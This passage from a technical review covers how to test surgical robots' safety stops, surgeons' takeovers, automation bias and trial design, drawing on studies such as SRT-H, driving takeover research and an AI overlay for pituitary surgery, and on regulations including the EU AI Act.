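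The robot also cut at only 2 mm per second and aimed to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. Kilmer and colleagues calculate that this gave the supervisor about three seconds to react if the needle headed straight for the tumour. But the closest cut in each procedure was on average 2.17 mm from the tumour, which would have left the supervisor only about one second.

### Correcting mistakes instead of stopping

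Some robots try to recover from their mistakes without involving the surgeon. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes one such robot. In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, it completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal every time without human intervention.

The robot's planner model processes the video and produces an ordinary instruction, a corrective instruction and a flag that selects between them. A second model turns the selected instruction into movement. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as after a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. In one recorded correction, the clip applier was aimed at both tubes and the planner redirected it to one.

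ZME Science reported that the robot completed 17 steps in each procedure and corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. Stopping for a person each time would have caused about 48 interruptions across eight procedures. In Thompson and colleagues' formula, *P* is close to zero for a needless correction because the surgeon does not have to do anything. A developer can therefore set a much lower threshold for self-correction than for stopping.

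The results are still limited. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%, and the organs did not bleed, although the researchers also tried red dye as imitation blood. Self-correction also depends on the planner detecting the mistake, so it won't help if the planner misidentifies the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The project page emphasises easy human intervention, for example through spoken corrections, which would let a surgeon redirect the robot without taking over the controls.

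Kilmer and colleagues chose not to use this approach for removing tumours, even though Axel Krieger worked on both robots. A cut that enters a tumour often looks normal, and the surgical team may learn of it only when a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. By then, cancer cells may have spread, which no corrective movement can undo.

In gallbladder surgery, the robot can reasonably correct the aim of a clip by itself, because a badly aimed clip is visible and harmless until it closes. Cutting the wrong duct is irreversible, so the robot should wait for a surgeon to confirm the anatomy before it cuts, however high its models' confidence scores are.

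## Testing stops and the surgeon's takeover

A stop protects the patient only if someone then takes over successfully. If a detector catches 95% of a robot's failures in time and surgeons rescue 90% of those cases, patients are protected in about 86% of failures. At that rescue rate, even a perfect detector could not raise the figure above 90%.

Developers have tested detectors far more than takeovers. In *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, Nagy and Haidegger (2022) found that research on automating parts of operations rarely tests the handover to the surgeon. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) likewise say that surgeons' oversight of such robots is underexplored. Thompson and colleagues, for example, report no takeover times and leave handovers to future work.

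### The four steps of a takeover

To take over from a robot, a surgeon has to notice that it has stopped, understand the scene, regain control of the instruments and act correctly. The surgeon can fail at any step, so each needs its own measure.

| Step | Measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time from the stop signal to the first look at the robot's picture | The surgeon carries on talking to the anaesthetist |
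| Understand | Score on questions about the scene | The surgeon does not know that a clip is half closed |
| Regain control | Takeover time | The surgeon gains control after the tissue has torn |
| Act correctly | Share of takeovers with a first-action error | The surgeon releases a clamped vessel |

When an overlay disappears, the surgeon already has control, so only the other three steps apply.

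*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of research on self-driving cars, defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, but that moment depends more on reflex and varies little between situations. A surgeon may also grip the controls well before knowing what to do with them, so a surgical study could stop timing at the first deliberate movement of an instrument. Takeover time differs from resumption lag because the surgeon is taking on the robot's task rather than returning to their own.

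The surgeon's first movement after taking over may also be wrong. Stanford Bio-X describes a test-track experiment in which 22 drivers took back control of a car and needed time to adjust if conditions such as speed had changed since they last steered. Similarly, a surgeon may pull too hard if the robot has stretched the tissue while in control. Researchers could record the instrument's force and path for the first few seconds after the takeover, as well as whether the surgeon chose the right action.

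Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Healthcare researchers most often measure it by pausing a simulation and asking participants questions. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a trial with intensive-care teams, paused one scenario after about five minutes for 13 questions. After a surgical robot stops, researchers could ask the surgeon where the needle is, why the robot stopped and what would happen if it opened its grip. The pause gives the surgeon time to think, so researchers should measure takeover time in separate runs.

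### What driving research can tell surgeons

Liang and colleagues describe an analysis of 520 takeover cases. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In four car manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, the mean was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not match those from real cars. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than average, so a system designed around the mean would leave them too little time.

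The driving review therefore proposes adding a margin:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

In a comparison of driving experiments, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time budgets left them another 6.00 seconds. If surgeons needed the same, a robot would have to stop almost nine seconds before harm occurred. The world-model detector that raised its alarm about a second after a failure began could not give that much warning unless the robot's safe state delayed the harm. However, more warning is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

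These times probably do not apply directly to surgery. A robot that can safely hold still gives the surgeon longer than a driver has in a car moving towards a hazard. But the surgeon also has to work out which instrument is holding which tissue, and how tightly, which is harder than taking in a familiar kind of road scene.

The closest experiment on surgical equipment also used driving. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* connected a da Vinci console, fitted with a steering wheel, to a driving simulator. Fifteen people typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then signalled them to take over, three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. In two of the four scenarios the pedestrian had stepped into the road, and in the other two the alarm was false.

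Takeover time averaged 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This does not mean that speed is unimportant, because the average driver had only about 0.3 seconds left, and taking over a tenth of a second sooner could hardly have helped.

Drivers who knew more about the scene had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios (correlations of −0.60 and −0.55), but the correlation across all four was weak and not significant (−0.23, p = 0.078). The paper concludes that understanding the situation plays a crucial role, which is plausible, but neither of the stronger correlations would be significant after a standard correction for testing four scenarios. Drivers also answered the questions about the scene after each run, so a crash could have affected what they remembered. One question was about the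 colour of the pedestrian's trousers, which a driver does not need to know.

Collisions were most common in the second scenario, in which the alarm was false but another car was approaching. Needless handovers can therefore cause accidents, the risk that *P* represents in the threshold formula. The experiment did not test boredom, because the car drove itself for less than a minute each time. A surgeon might supervise a robot for an hour before it stops, and Nagy and Haidegger warn that awareness may fall in the meantime.

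### What emergency drills can tell surgeons

Sometimes a surgeon cannot take over through the robot, and the team has to undock it by detaching its arms and moving it away from the patient. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes a partial example from one of five remote operations, in which a cable fault interrupted the remote surgeon's commands and the team beside the patient completed about the last ten minutes without harm. A safe stop would not have been enough if nobody there had been able to finish the operation.

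Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, timed six teams treating a simulated cardiac arrest while a robot was attached to a manikin. After the first round, the teams learned a standard emergency procedure. The third round came unannounced three to five months later.

| Average time | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cardiac arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 s | 12.8 s | 7.2 s |
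| Undocking | 29.7 s | 30.0 s | 33.0 s |
| From cardiac arrest to first chest compression | 58.2 s | 46.8 s | 31.8 s |

Timing each step showed that the teams improved by starting sooner and, in some runs, by beginning compressions before they had finished undocking. They did not detach the robot any faster. The step times also help explain why the Hugo robot took twice as long to undock as da Vinci (41.0 seconds against 20.8) without significantly delaying compressions. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, staff started compressions once the instruments were out but while some arms were still attached.

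Faster emergency switches from robotic to open surgery may also involve fewer errors. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations by Zattoni and colleagues in which teams practised this switch. The time to switch fell by 55.2%, and slower attempts tended to contain more errors (R² = 0.67), possibly because correcting an error takes time. Of the errors, 70% involved the order of the steps.

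Researchers can score such errors against a list of correct actions. *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) counted critical actions and measured the time needed to reach the patient. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) provides a fuller list of 37 statements, on which at least 80% of an international panel agreed. All 40 panellists who voted on the question agreed that, in a controlled undocking, an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. The panel did not vote on the overall order of the steps, although order was the main problem in Zattoni and colleagues' simulations. About a third of the original 52 panellists had never experienced an emergency undocking.

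Drills are more informative about regaining control and acting than about noticing and understanding. A cardiac arrest on a monitor is hard to misread, and the surgeon knows where the instruments are because they were operating until that moment. A robot that stops because its models disagree may give no visible reason. The drill times may also be too optimistic. The same staff had taken 4.0 minutes to undock da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo in real operations, although those were not emergencies.

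### A test in four stages

No single test can measure both the detector and the takeover, so developers could proceed in stages that gradually add people and risk.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running on recorded operations | Needless stops per hour in ordinary surgery | Whether anyone could take over |
| Deliberate faults without a patient | Missed stops and late stops | How often each fault occurs in practice |
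| Simulation with busy or interrupted surgeons | Takeover times, first-action errors and simulated injuries | How surgeons behave after months without a stop |
| Supervised use in patients | Whether the earlier results hold in real conditions | The rate of rare missed stops |

Silent running works best for overlays, because experts can check each outline against the recorded anatomy. With a robot, the recording shows how the tissue responded to the surgeon, not how it would have responded to the robot. Reviewers can judge whether a proposed movement looks sensible but often cannot tell whether the whole task would have failed. They cannot test Thompson and colleagues' signal this way, because it depends on what happens after the robot's first movement.

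In the second stage, developers cause problems on purpose, a method called fault injection. They can release smoke, put blood on the lens, move the camera, corrupt the software or make the robot drop a needle. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) used software faults in a simulator to imitate robot failures without damaging a real robot. It found that errors depended on the movement under way, so developers should inject each fault at several points. For example, they could make the robot drop the needle before it enters the tissue and, in another test, halfway through a stitch.

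The monitor in that paper had an average F1 score of 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are true. A monitor could score 0.88 by catching 98% of errors with 80% of its alarms true, or by catching 80% of errors with 98% of its alarms true. Those two monitors would affect patients very differently, so developers should report the two shares separately.

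Developers also need harmless versions of each fault, such as thin smoke through which the robot still succeeds. Without them, a rule that stopped the robot at any sign of smoke would look perfect.

In the third stage, the robot stops while the surgeon is doing something else, such as controlling a simulated bleed with one instrument or answering a question about another patient. Some stops should be unnecessary, and there should be some long periods without any. After its first trial, *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised takeover test for drivers, used fewer takeover scenarios and more varied distractor scenarios. It also found that people reacted differently to an urgent sound and a soft one, so researchers should test the robot with the alarm it will use in practice.

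The simulation should include the staff beside the patient. Wong and Crowe note that surgeons absorbed in the console may lose track of what is happening in the room, while bedside staff may disengage because the surgeon controls more of the instruments. Researchers should also analyse each surgeon's first unexpected stop separately, because everyone will expect another after it.

Some simulated runs should contain a failure that the robot does not detect, to see whether the surgeon steps in. The surgeon may not notice the failure. In earlier work by Cho and colleagues, people who checked whether a scan was correctly aligned with a patient's spine distinguished larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking.

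A staged clinical trial could begin with supervised use on steps where mistakes are visible and reversible. Careful supervision makes missed stops harder to count, because once the surgeon overrides the robot, nobody knows whether it would have stopped on its own. Developers should therefore log every override as a possible missed stop and review it. Empleo and colleagues suggest using surgeons' corrections to train the robot further. That could prevent repeated mistakes, but the retrained system's stopping threshold would need to be tested again.

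Few systems that learn by trial and error are close to this stage. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of robots that learn from trial and error, from demonstrations or with large general-purpose models. Most used simulation, and none reported a robot trained by trial and error operating autonomously in a living person. Where researchers tested the same system in simulation and on a physical robot, the success rate on the physical robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

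### How many failures a test needs

A detector that misses nothing in a small test may still miss many failures in use. If it misses each failure independently with probability *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* failures is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In tests on beef, Thompson and colleagues' rotational rule caught all 10 failures, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 26%. It also caught the only failure in their two-arm task, but that result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%.

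The table shows how many failures a test needs to establish that the true miss rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | If the detector misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 failures | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A robot that failed at 5% of its tasks would have to attempt about 6,000 to produce the 299 failures needed, so developers have to stage them. They must also choose the number of failures in advance. If they adjust the threshold after a miss, they have to start counting again with new failures, because the earlier ones helped shape the rule.

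The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Dropping the same needle 299 times in the same place tests little more than one situation. Dividing 300 failures equally among six kinds of fault gives a broader test, but even if all 50 failures of one kind are caught, the true miss rate for that kind could still be almost 6%.

The same numbers apply to takeovers. To show that fewer than 5% of surgeons would take longer than a set limit, researchers would need to test 59 surgeons and find that all of them finished within it. Repeated attempts by a few surgeons would not be enough, because each surgeon tends to be consistently fast or slow.

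### Choosing the faults

Even 299 staged failures give a misleading result if they differ from the failures that occur in operations. Suppose a detector misses 1% of failures caused by smoke and 20% of those caused by a moved camera. If smoke causes 90% of the failures in the test and a moved camera causes the rest, the overall miss rate is 2.9%. If the two causes are equally common in real operations, the miss rate there is 10.5%.

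A rule tuned on staged faults may also rely on signs that appear only in staged faults. The world-model detector, for instance, caught a smaller share of natural failures than of induced ones. Developers can check for this by tuning on some kinds of fault and testing on others. For example, they could set the threshold using smoke and dropped needles, then test it on blood and moved cameras. The test should also include mild and combined faults, such as light smoke with a slightly displaced camera.

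Real incidents are a good source of faults to test. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* based its scenarios on reports to the FDA, including one in which the robot became temporarily unavailable. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, seven staff had experienced emergency instrument removal, and four attributed it to power failures, overheating or an unresponsive system. A detector that analyses only the camera picture could miss all of these faults.

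Incident reports mostly describe robots that surgeons control directly, so they contain few examples of a robot carrying out a wrong plan with high confidence. Developers have to create those cases, for instance with a model of misleading bile duct anatomy. Smoke and dropped needles are much easier to stage, but a test limited to them would omit the failures that uncertainty signals are least likely to catch.

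### Reporting stops and their consequences together

Missed stops, needless stops and harm after stopping need to appear side by side, because improving one can make another worse. The table compares two invented rules, each tested on 200 failures during 100 hours of simulated robot operation.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | 4 of 200 (2%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Needless stops per hour | 6 | 0.5 |
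| Injuries after missed stops | 3 | 8 |
| Injuries after needed stops | 20 | 8 |
| Injuries after needless stops | 6 | 0 |
| All injuries | 29 | 16 |

Rule A misses fewer failures but leads to more injuries. Surgeons using it face about 600 needless stops, so they may dismiss genuine ones. Reporting only the miss rate would make Rule A look safer than it is.

Needless stops should be counted per hour of robot operation, because the percentage of tasks interrupted depends on how developers divide the work. The same stops can give a different percentage if suturing is counted as one long task or as twenty single stitches. The hourly rate should be reported with a confidence interval. Four needless stops in 10 hours is a rate of 0.4 an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0.

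A late stop should count as a missed stop if it leaves less time than surgeons need to take over. Researchers should base the time needed on the slower measured takeovers, for example by using the time within which 95% of surgeons succeed. If 95% take over within 12 seconds and the tissue will tear in 8, the stop came too late, even if the average surgeon needs only 3.

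## Using these endpoints in trials and in regulation

After a system passes its simulator tests, researchers still have to start using it on patients safely and find out whether it helps them. IDEAL, a framework for surgical research, sets out the order of such studies, and DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the early ones.

### IDEAL and DECIDE-AI

Surgeons and methodologists introduced the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) in 2009 because a new operation, unlike a new drug, keeps changing while surgeons learn it. Later versions added a Stage 0 for work done before the first use in a patient.

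| Stage | Typical study | Human-factors work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before patients | Laboratory tests and simulation | Planted errors, workload, takeovers |
| 1, Idea | The first few patients | Start-up faults, distraction, obvious misreadings |
| 2a, Development | A small series while the system still changes | How each change affects the way surgeons use it |
| 2b, Exploration | A larger series, usually at several hospitals | Learning curves, differences between surgeons |
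| 3, Assessment | Usually a randomised trial | The effect of one fixed version on decisions and patients |
| 4, Long-term study | Registries and surveillance | Loss of skill, drifting performance, rare injuries |

IDEAL calls for researchers to report every modification at Stage 2a and to study learning curves at Stage 2b. It does not prescribe a workload questionnaire or a measure of reliance, so most entries in the last column are suggestions.

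DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, roughly IDEAL Stages 1 and 2. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Several items concern the system's users. Researchers should describe how they recruited and trained users, how the output appeared to users, and which human-factors methods the study used. In the results, they should report how often users used the system and whether they used it as intended, along with workflow changes, malfunctions and errors, usability, and learning curves.

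Under DECIDE-AI, studies should also report how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. But the item does not require separate figures for right and wrong advice, so a study could comply fully without revealing over-reliance. DECIDE-AI has no separate items for cognitive load or interruptions. It is a reporting guideline, so a study with poor results can also comply.

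### The first pituitary patients

The overlay for pituitary surgery has followed this path. Its simulated trial was Stage 0, and its first use in patients, at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London, was Stage 1.

A June 2026 preprint, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports on the first six patients. The system ran in four of the operations, and a restart fault stopped it in the other two. Khan and colleagues later reported that it had run in six of eight operations, presumably with no new failures. That is a failure rate of 25%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 65%. The failures harmed no one, but in routine use they would delay the start of an operation.

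The overlay was a teaching aid, shown on a secondary monitor to keep the surgeon's main view clear. Between cases, the team trained the model on more data and upgraded the firmware. Observers in the room and blinded reviewers of the recordings found no significant distraction to the main surgeon and no AI-related complications.

Six operations without significant distraction are compatible with a true rate of significant distraction as high as 39%. The arrangement also made distraction unlikely, because the overlay is outside the surgeon's main line of sight and, according to a Pituitary Foundation article co-written by the surgeon Hani Marcus, is off by default. The result supports a larger series with the same arrangement, but it would not justify moving the outlines to the main screen.

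### The registered plan and the operation in the news

The study's registry record (NCT07568366), reproduced in Syfrah (2026), describes a single-hospital, unblinded design with no comparison group. The plan is for about six cases at Stage 1 and then 20–30 at Stage 2a, with a target of 30 participants.

| Registered outcome | What the team will assess |
|---|---|
| Feasibility (primary) | Observation, questionnaires on implementation and human factors, interviews with the surgical team |
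| Safety during surgery | Surgeon distraction, team disruption |
| Safety just after surgery | Accuracy, volatility and delay of the AI's output |
| Education | How much the team learns |
| Surgical outcomes | Results over an average of one year |

The record names distraction and disruption, which is good because most studies of overlays leave them out. But it does not define either one or set an acceptable limit, and it lists no measure of reliance. Even if 30 operations passed without a distraction, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

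On 27 August 2026, University College London Hospitals announced an AI-guided brain operation that it called the world's first of its kind. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reported that the 48-year-old patient had volunteered for a clinical trial. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* reported that the operation took place in May and that the announcement did not give the trial's name, size or design.

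It almost certainly belongs to the series in the preprint. The hospital and surgical team are the same, and The Pituitary Foundation's article about the patient uses a picture from the preprint and describes the first six successful uses. The link to the registry record is a little weaker because none of these accounts gives the registration number, but the hospital, the procedure and the planned six-case first stage match. The record's estimated start date, 1 June, is after the operation, but the team submitted the record in March and last updated it at the end of April. If this is the right record, the team named its outcomes before treating the first patient.

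The descriptions differ on who was meant to look at the screen. The record describes tablets for trainees and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon", whereas The Pituitary Foundation describes the surgeon calling up the overlay with a pedal. This affects what patients should hear beforehand. Patient.info's *AI in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a plain-language summary of the record, tells patients the operation will be exactly the same whether or not they take part. That is reasonable if only trainees and nurses see the outlines, but not if the surgeon does, because a wrong outline could then change where the surgeon cuts. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain the AI's role to patients and how they will check and override it.

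The news reports also gave the AI more credit than the study supports. The patient's sight improved, but removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves often improves sight, and nobody knows how the operation would have gone without the overlay. If this was the first of the six successful uses, as "world's first" implies, it was also the operation in which the model wrongly marked sella over a carotid artery. The Pituitary Foundation was more careful, stating in its article that the study was not designed to show fewer complications, and that hormone results and hospital stays were broadly similar to those of earlier patients.

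### Few surgeons and no blinding

A trial that compares operations with and without AI faces difficulties that a drug trial mostly avoids. The surgeon receives the AI, but the patient benefits or is harmed, and there are far fewer surgeons than patients.

One surgeon's decisions resemble each other, so 100 decisions by one surgeon contain less information than one decision each by 100 surgeons. If each surgeon makes *m* decisions and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same surgeon, then:

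$$\text{effective number of decisions} = \frac{\text{total decisions}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the gallbladder experiment with mock overlays, 19 surgeons made 231 decisions, about 12 each. If ρ were 0.1, those decisions would be equivalent to about 109 independent ones. More frames would not have helped much, because at that ρ each surgeon can contribute at most the equivalent of 10 independent decisions. Only recruiting more surgeons can raise the total past that limit, and this is hard for a rare operation. Most pituitary surgeons perform 10 to 20 pituitary operations a year, according to The Pituitary Foundation.

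Surgeons know whether they are using an overlay, but the reviewers who judge the result can be blinded. If the outlines are on a separate monitor, the recording from the surgical camera looks the same in both groups, so reviewers can score it without knowing which group it came from. Surgeons rate their own workload knowing whether they had the overlay, which is a good reason not to make workload ratings the main endpoint.

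The research team's presence can also distort a trial. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* (Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues) reports that a nurse wanted the vendor or researcher in the room when a team first used a new system. That is sensible for safety, but an engineer in the room may take ten seconds to fix a cable problem that would interrupt the team for ten minutes in an ordinary hospital.

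### What effect a trial estimates

As surgeons use an AI system, they may learn where it fails, stop checking it or start ignoring it, so its effect on a surgeon's first operation with it may differ from its effect on the twentieth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with such changes. They define four effects. The table applies these to a surgeon's twentieth operation, with invented success rates of 70% for surgeons who have never used AI, 80% for those using it for the first time, 74% for those who have used it in all 20 operations, and 66% for those who used it in the first 19 but not the twentieth.

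| Effect | Comparison at operation 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI in all 20 operations, against none | 74 − 70 = +4 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time, against none | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | AI in all 20, against AI for the first time | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Skilling | AI in the first 19 only, against none | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects:

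$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

A trial that reported only the global effect would show a modest benefit of four points, but not that the benefit had been larger at first or that surgeons' unassisted performance had declined. Wang and Baiocchi suggest different remedies for different patterns. If a system does harm at first and helps later, surgeons could get through the early period in a simulator. If the benefit fades, surgeons may be relying on the system too much or ignoring it, and interviews can help researchers tell which.

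These definitions also show what goes wrong in a crossover trial, where each surgeon works both with and without AI. Suppose half the surgeons have AI in the first period and half in the second, and that AI adds 10 points whenever someone first uses it. Surgeons who start with AI carry the skilling effect, λ, into their period without it, so the trial estimates:

$$\frac{\delta_1 + (\delta_2 - \lambda_2)}{2} = \frac{10 + (10 + 4)}{2} = 12 \text{ points}$$

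The loss of skill makes the AI look better because it lowers the scores the AI is compared with. If surgeons had instead learned from the AI and kept a four-point gain, the estimate would fall to 8. A break between periods, such as the two weeks or more in the simulated pituitary trial, helps people forget a particular case but does little to undo general learning or the effects of lost practice.

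Another common design randomises each decision, so a surgeon might have AI on Monday and not on Tuesday. This doesn't show what happens under constant use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, half the decisions are assisted, and long exposure makes people up to 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Over a long trial, randomising each decision would understate the benefit of constant use by 8 points. If people instead learned to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, with an effect of the same strength, the design would understate the benefit by 10 points. If they developed alert fatigue, the design would overstate the benefit.

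Automation bias adds to the benefit because the model scores each decision only as right or wrong, which makes following a system that is right 90% of the time look good. This scoring is a poor fit for surgery, where one wrong cut near an artery can outweigh many small improvements.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people always have AI, some never do, some gain it at different times and others lose it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many people. With *T* time points there are 2*T* schedules, so following surgeons through 10 operations takes at least 20 surgeons, even with only one on each schedule. In one set of simulations of automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision when past exposure had a strong effect, and more than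 3,600 when it had a weak effect.

Few surgical trials will recruit 175 surgeons. It is more practical to assign each surgeon to AI or no AI for the whole trial, and to look for changes in skill and reliance in a simulator. Wang and Baiocchi also suggest considering this kind of assignment when numbers are small. Surgeons at the same hospital will talk about the system, so assigning whole hospitals may be better. The software also has to stay the same throughout, because otherwise nobody can separate a change in the surgeons from a change in the model. The pituitary system was still changing between cases, so it was not ready for this kind of trial.

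### Endpoints for one trial

Suppose researchers want to test a finished version of the pituitary overlay at IDEAL Stage 3. They assign each surgeon to have the overlay available in either all or none of their next 10 operations. The main endpoint is whether the surgeon opens the bone fully over the sella without going beyond its edge.

If 70% of openings meet that standard without AI and the researchers hope for 85% with it, a conventional calculation gives 118 independent operations per group. With 10 operations per surgeon and a ρ of 0.1, they need 1.9 times as many operations, which means 23 surgeons in each group and 460 operations in all. Most surgeons would take between six months and a year to do their 10 operations.

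| Endpoint | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, safe opening (main) | Two experts judge the ordinary video without knowing the group | Every operation |
| Reliance | Share of wrong outlines accepted and right ones rejected | In a simulator, before the first operation and after the tenth |
| Cognitive load | Mental demands rating for the bone opening alone | Straight after each operation |
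| Interruptions | Number and length, including set-up faults | Every operation, in both groups |
| Stops | Outlines wrongly left on or wrongly hidden, per hour of display | Every operation with AI |
| Skill without AI | Dice score on unassisted video clips | Before and after, in both groups |

The reliance test has to take place in a simulator because it would be unethical to deliberately show a surgeon a wrong outline beside a patient's carotid artery. Some wrong outlines will still appear by accident during real operations, and reviewers should record how the surgeon responded to each one, but there may be too few to calculate a useful rate.

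The researchers should also log how long each surgeon has the overlay on. Some of the surgeons Lia and colleagues interviewed expected to switch an overlay on briefly to check their position, while others wanted it on all the time. If most surgeons in the trial hardly used it, a null result would be weak evidence about the quality of the outlines.

A stopping rule based on injuries alone would react too slowly. Suppose surgeons injure a carotid artery in 0.5% of operations. If the overlay made no difference, we would expect about one injury in the 230 operations with AI. A rule that stopped the trial at the fourth injury would then have only a 3% chance of stopping it by mistake, but if the overlay tripled the risk, the rule would still fail to stop the trial more than half the time.

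Near misses are more common than injuries, so they give an earlier warning. The researchers could count every operation in which a surgeon starts to open the bone where a wrong outline suggested, whether or not the patient is harmed. If they could accept this in 2% of operations but not in 10%, they could halt the trial at the fourth such event in the first 50 operations with AI. This rule has about a 2% chance of halting the trial when the true rate is 2%, and a 75% chance when it is 10%. Recruitment should also pause after any carotid injury in the AI group until a committee independent of the developers has watched the video.

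If the developers then alter the model, the count has to start again for the new version, and results from the two versions should not be pooled as if they came from one system.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators already expect manufacturers to study how people use a device, but mostly to find flaws in its design rather than to measure reliance.

| Text | What it covers | Main demand on human factors |
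|---|---|---|
| FDA human-factors guidance (2016) | Medical devices in the US | Test critical tasks with people who represent the real users |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (January 2025) | AI functions in devices | Explain the AI's role and limits, and check that users understand them |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) | Medical devices, internationally | Follow a documented process from likely use errors to a final usability evaluation |
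| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Surgical robots, internationally | Meet requirements for basic safety and essential performance |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Let people oversee, override and stop the system |

FDA guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers who depart from it usually have to justify their approach. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. For an overlay, this would presumably include noticing that an outline is wrong. The 2016 guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If 10% of surgeons would make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 will make it during the test, which makes a test of this size useful for finding design flaws. But if all 15 get the task right, the true failure rate could still be as high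 as 18%, so passing the test is weak evidence that surgeons will reject wrong outlines.

IEC 62366-1 covers the manufacturer's process but lets the manufacturer set the number of participants and the acceptable error rate. IEC 80601-2-77 applies to robots, not to an overlay on a separate screen. "Essential performance" means a clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For a robot holding a bleeding vessel closed, that could include keeping its grip after a fault, so the manufacturer may have to show both that the robot can stop and that stopping is safe.

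Article 14 comes closest to the endpoints described here. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state. Surgical AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, however, and a manufacturer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual. A measured rate of over-reliance would be much better evidence.

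As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to confirm which date is in force before planning.

Software updates complicate all these rules. King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* describes a paper arguing that approval of a fixed design suits adaptive AI poorly and calling for standard trial metrics. The FDA partly addresses this by letting developers submit a plan for future changes in advance and then make those changes without a new application, as Hashimoto and colleagues explain. Developers can use such a plan to check that accuracy has not fallen, but surgeons may still misjudge the updated system. If they have learned that an overlay fails behind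 smoke, and the new version handles smoke well but fails on scar tissue, their trust no longer fits the system even though the system has become more accurate. A short repeat of the reliance test after each major update would detect this.

### Liability and reported injuries

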